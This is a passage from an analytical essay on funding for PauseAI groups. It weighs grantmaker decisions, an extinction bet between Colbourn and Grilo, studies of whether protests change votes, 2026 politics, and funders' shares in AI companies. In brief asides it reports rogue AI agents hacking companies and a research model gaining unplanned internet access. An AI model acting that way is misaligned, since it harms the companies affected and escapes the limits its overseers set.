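Small donors have been slower to follow. PauseAI US did well in the EA Forum's 2024 donation election, where users vote on how to divide a common fund, but just missed a payout. Elmore says some readers gave separately because of the discussion. She did not take part the following year, partly because her father was dying, and wrote that arguing with EAs was no longer worth her time.

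### What the funders decided

In 2024 PauseAI US received several speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) but nothing in its main round. Some SFF grantmakers had therefore liked the application enough to fund it early. SFF guarantees consideration in a main round only to applicants who have a speculation grant. The result surprised Elmore, who was still waiting for feedback in November 2024. A reader of her appeal asked how far other donors should treat such a refusal as a warning. It is some evidence, but if donors copied every refusal, a few grantmakers would decide for the whole field.

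In the 2026 discussion of the PauseAI split, a commenter claimed that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy, including for PauseAI. If there was such a block, it did not last, since SFF's 2026 recommendations include about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, roughly 4–7% of the $20–40 million SFF expected to distribute that year.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has not funded PauseAI US, and the only account of why comes from Elmore. In 2024 she wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that it would not fund the group "for political reasons". She later said that it had given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause and that its real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests. She has published no documents that would let an outsider check her account.

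As a forum user pointed out to Elmore, a funder's reason for refusing a grant could be anything from strong opposition to a judgement that the project falls just short of the bar. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, has said that its AI staff disagree a good deal about which grants clear the bar, and that they have never decided this by majority vote. He also shared examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies, because some people doubted that they often did so. The examples are fair evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates criticism of the companies, but they don't show that it would fund a campaign to shut down their main work.

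Muehlhauser has also given the best public explanation of why a grantmaker might give campaigns low priority. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone will probably die or lose power. He says people who believe this should say so loudly, because the greatest barrier to action is a lack of political will. But he credits most concrete progress, including national AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and company RSPs, to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. The RSPs look less solid since Anthropic's retreat, which somewhat strengthens the case for outside pressure.

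Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, gave PauseAI Global $480,000 through SFF, so it is hard to argue that he refuses to fund pause advocacy altogether. The grant does not contradict Elmore's account of her own group, which has a different leader and a much more confrontational style.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has supported both organisations. Its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US pays for public awareness and community engagement around the message that nobody should build powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe. FLI did not need much persuading from Colbourn, since it had published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The grant covers about five and a half months of the $440,000 budget that Elmore projected in her appeal for 2026, which aimed to raise $1 million. She named SFF and FLI among her funders and said her group was healthier for having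 many sources of money.

PauseAI UK was much less financially secure. PauseAI Global could fund it only until the end of June 2026, and shortly before then Miller reported that individuals had given about £5,000 since he published his appeal. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* called Miller one of the most competent people in the field and said the group should continue to get funding. By the time of its appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK had raised around £13,000 in two months and had enough money for about three more months at its lowest level of spending. At £100,000 a year, two months cost nearly £17,000, so small donations covered more than three-quarters of its costs but left nothing for a reserve.

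## The points on which the two sides part, and the evidence

Small donations can keep a group like PauseAI UK running for a few months. Whether larger donors should also fund such groups depends on how likely a catastrophe is in the next few years, what campaign money achieves, and how much to trust funders who own shares in AI companies.

### The bet on 2027

Colbourn and Vasco Grilo have bet on whether AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2027. Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000 in 2024, and Colbourn owes him €20,000 if Colbourn or his heirs are alive after 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* sets the repayment for January 2028 and adjusts it for US consumer price inflation from April 2024.

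Colbourn and Grilo had earlier discussed $10,000 against about $19,000. Anyone who values money equally at both dates breaks even when the chance of having to repay, multiplied by the repayment, equals the sum received. That chance is 10/19, or 53%, in the earlier version and 50% on the final terms. Grilo assumed that shares would earn 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet and raise the break-even chance of survival to 60%. Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to pay, so by his own odds he came out about €2,000 ahead.

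Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, still thought it was a bad bet, because an ordinary loan would also go unpaid after human extinction and would usually cost less. Doubling the money in 3.67 years is a return of about 21% a year on top of inflation. Colbourn answered that he could get only loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Even at 15% he would have owed about €16,700, so Stein-Perlman was right that a loan would have been cheaper.

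Colbourn cared more about the public signal than the price, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the risk altogether. For about a year he had offered similar terms on X, for up to $250,000, and one person accepted, for about $30. One critic thought publicity bets were slightly harmful, because they make it harder to infer what people believe from the bets they accept. The complaint is fair here, because Colbourn expected investment gains that would roughly cover the repayment, so he could have accepted the bet even if he had been certain that humanity would survive.

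Caplan, who made the smaller bet with Colbourn in 2026, says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years before a catastrophe. Colbourn borrowed to try to prevent the catastrophe, which makes more sense for someone who thinks it can be prevented.

The bet also leaves out part of what people mean by doom. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left people alive, Colbourn would still have to pay.

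Grilo's own figure, a one in ten million chance of extinction each year, has a weak basis too. He started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of extinction per year. He then cut that to a tenth, reasoning that people have tight control over AI development. In the same comment he broke the figure down into a 0.1% chance that the world economy grows by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of extinction if it does. These multiply to one in ten million, but he chose them to be consistent with that figure, so they add no support to it. Colbourn objected that there was no significant technology for almost all of the last million years, and that a better comparison is *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species.

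IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher warned in September 2026 of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 100,000 times Grilo's estimate. This is one person's judgement, but the researcher works for a company building the technology. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) describes widespread press coverage that month of rogue AI agents hacking companies. Those incidents were nowhere near extinction, but they make it harder to argue that people have tight control of AI.

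If everyone is alive in January 2028, a reader who began undecided between the two men should favour Grilo by about two to one, because Colbourn gave survival roughly a 50% chance and Grilo gave it nearly 100%. This would mostly be evidence against Colbourn's timeline for AGI. If nobody has built AGI by then, his 90% estimate of doom given AGI will remain untested. Donors would learn more from bets on earlier events, such as whether AI will do AI research as well as the best company staff by a set date, and whether outside testers can then confirm that its developers control it.

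### What campaign money buys

A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in 2026 estimated that AI safety funders directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and expected the total to pass a billion in 2026. PauseAI Global spent less than $200,000 a year on average in its first three years. Even if the 2025 total was only $200 million, PauseAI Global's average annual spending was less than 0.1% of it.

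The comparison supports Colbourn's complaint of neglect but overstates the neglect, because many other groups also campaign. ControlAI, for instance, briefs politicians on the dangers of frontier AI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 protesters across the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and National Nurses United, but neither PauseAI group. These organisations have their own members and money, and little of that money would appear in a count of AI safety grants.

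The 2026 grants have also changed what another donation to PauseAI Global would buy. Its leaders had said they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to carry out their growth plan. That plan includes directors for policy, operations and fundraising, two more regional organisers and new chapters in Asia. The $1.5 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended would pay for about 18 months of it. Further gifts would go towards a $3.5 million version with five regional organisers and the group's first paid publicity campaigns. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, who is asking for the money, is more than 80% confident that ten times as much would produce a large and effective movement within two years. He leaves open whether such a movement would be decisive.

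Research on protest gives a more independent view. Researchers can't assign protests at random, so the best studies use rain, which keeps people at home and whose location on a given day has little to do with local politics. If places where it rained on the day of a protest later vote differently from dry ones, and rain on other days makes no such difference, the protest is probably the cause. In *Do protests work?*, Dickens (2025) found five such studies, all American. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

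| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 points | Slightly overstated certainty |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates | +2.48 points | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used other weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Environmental attitudes in later surveys | +0.90 points | Could be chance, though the effect on people under 20 was clearer |
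| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 points | Similar results for periods without the protests |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters | −5.56 points | Only medium quality, in Dickens's judgement |

The Tea Party researchers tried 627 other dates, and rain on almost none of them appeared to have as large an effect as rain on the day of the protests. The Black Lives Matter researchers tried nine other periods and got statistically significant results for six, so Dickens left their study out of his average. Combining the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results, he found a gain of about 1.6 points. To allow for unpublished disappointing results, he then added a hypothetical study with no effect for each real one, which halved the gain to 0.8 points and left it barely significant. He is 90% confident that protests work in some settings.

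All the peaceful protests in Dickens's average were large and nationwide, with aims within ordinary politics. None of the studies tested whether protest changed policy, which is what a donor to PauseAI most needs to know. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, has medium confidence that protests can shift votes by 2–5%, but low confidence that they can influence policy. A commenter on *Protest movements*, the group's post about its research, objected that the group graded evidence by counting the studies in favour of a conclusion. Dickens used a much stricter standard and still thought the group's ratings on votes and public opinion were fair.

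The voting results suggest that marches of the size PauseAI can organise would win few votes. PauseAI UK marched through London on 21 November 2026 with hundreds of people, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026), or about 1,000, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The Tea Party study implies about 12.6 extra votes per protester. If that held in Britain, 1,000 marchers would add fewer than 13,000 votes nationwide. A march that small has to work in some other way, such as by attracting press coverage or recruiting people who then lobby.

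European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s are a closer parallel because they aimed to stop a new technology. *Go Mobilize?* (2023) uses them to examine whether protest could bring about an American-led pause within five years. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years. But one success doesn't show how often such campaigns fail, and Europe could act without a worldwide treaty.

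PauseAI's own list of results is mostly contacts and publicity. Its German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement supporting red lines for AI. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference PauseAI held there in February 2026. One member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. Her request fits PauseAI's theory that politicians need organised voters behind them before they act, but it is only one politician's remark.

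### Who moved the politics of 2026

PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, and the group called it the largest AI safety protest to date. The march reached well beyond specialists. The people interviewed for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* had not been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and a group coordinating demonstrations against data centres helped the organisers.

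The bigger change came in September. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said the message had suddenly clicked once the public heard that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI caused neither that warning nor the hacking incidents, but it had grown from two protesters in 2023 into a group that could take in new supporters. Its leaders argue that campaigners have to build this capacity before a crisis briefly makes change possible. The September sign-ups support that argument as far as recruitment goes.

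Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well, the industry's did poorly, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. Little of this points to a global stop. The candidates' issues were closer to those of the broad coalitions than to PauseAI's warnings of extinction, and new laws would still need President Trump's signature.

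AI companies have also begun to talk about limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. That accident prompted the pause. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Protesters may have made it easier to propose this, but a year of accidents and warnings from insiders explains the proposal at least as well.

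Grassroots campaigns therefore deserve credit for organising some of the alarm of 2026, but there is little evidence that they created it. PauseAI could cheaply learn more about its influence. Its chapters use a tool that helps supporters send personalised emails to a list of politicians. A chapter could write to a random half of its list for six months, then compare what the two halves said, signed and voted for. This would give donors an estimate of what the emails achieve.

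### Shares in AI companies

Colbourn has written that grantmakers underinvest in work on a pause because of "corruption of the entire mission by Anthropic shareholding", and that he hopes Dustin Moskovitz will change his mind in time. He considers Anthropic far worse than FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor before it collapsed in 2022, because he thinks Anthropic endangers everyone alive. He asks its employees to resign and make a public statement, and its shareholders to sell, if possible before the company goes public. He also left EA and changed his X profile to read "Ex-EA (left over EA's anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance)".

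The financial ties are public. Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round, and Tallinn has also invested in DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy and used to oversee its grants, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He has said that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have started without him. His giving also rises with his wealth, and he thinks it is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should do well. He still calls the criticism fair and says he is open to improving the policy. He also concedes that the shares are hard to turn into cash, so the policy "does not work too well" if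 AGI is very close. Colbourn expects AGI to be that close, so Tallinn's defence is much weaker on his timelines.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and feared that a stake would bias what he thought and said. Colbourn's worry about bias is evidently not limited to people who have campaigned for a pause.

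A commenter on PauseAI US's 2024 fundraising appeal wrote that Tallinn appoints other people to make SFF's grant decisions because of his conflict of interest. That weakens the link between his shares and any particular grant. The commenter also suspected that these people may favour the industry more than they realise, and another commenter presumed that Tallinn keeps a veto. Tallinn says that about half of his giving does not appear on SFF's list of grants, so SFF's safeguards may not cover all of it.

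Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, explaining that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and that confusion about his role was a significant problem given his marriage to Anthropic's president. He stayed on the board for the time being. Asked about selling the Anthropic shares, he said that the decision was his wife's and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that he could not claim to be impartial while married to her, whether or not she owned any. He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him, and that the policies he recommends would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. That is a good answer to the charge that he argues for his own profit, but it doesn't show how Open Philanthropy chose its grants while he oversaw them.

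A list of funders' investments is not enough to show that those investments affect their grants. SFF's 2026 recommendations pose a problem for Colbourn's argument, since the money for PauseAI Global came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two Anthropic investors he would have most reason to suspect. Tallinn also says that the Future of Life Institute, which has funded both PauseAI groups, follows a policy like his own. So a funder can profit from AI and still pay for pause advocacy. Owning shares might still make such grants smaller or later, and the large sums did arrive three years after PauseAI began.

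A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker gives another explanation for some refusals, saying that the organisation regularly rejected or delayed plausibly good proposals because it had too few staff to assess them. The grantmaker also says that funders sometimes have firm preferences against things their staff would like to support, though this was rarely a problem in the grantmaker's own work. Such preferences could introduce bias, but the grantmaker does not connect them with shares.

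Outsiders would need to see how funders with and without stakes in AI companies judged the same applications to settle the matter. SFF already asks its recommenders to put numbers on the value of each project. It could publish the numbers they gave PauseAI and PauseAI US, and state which recommenders hold shares in AI companies.
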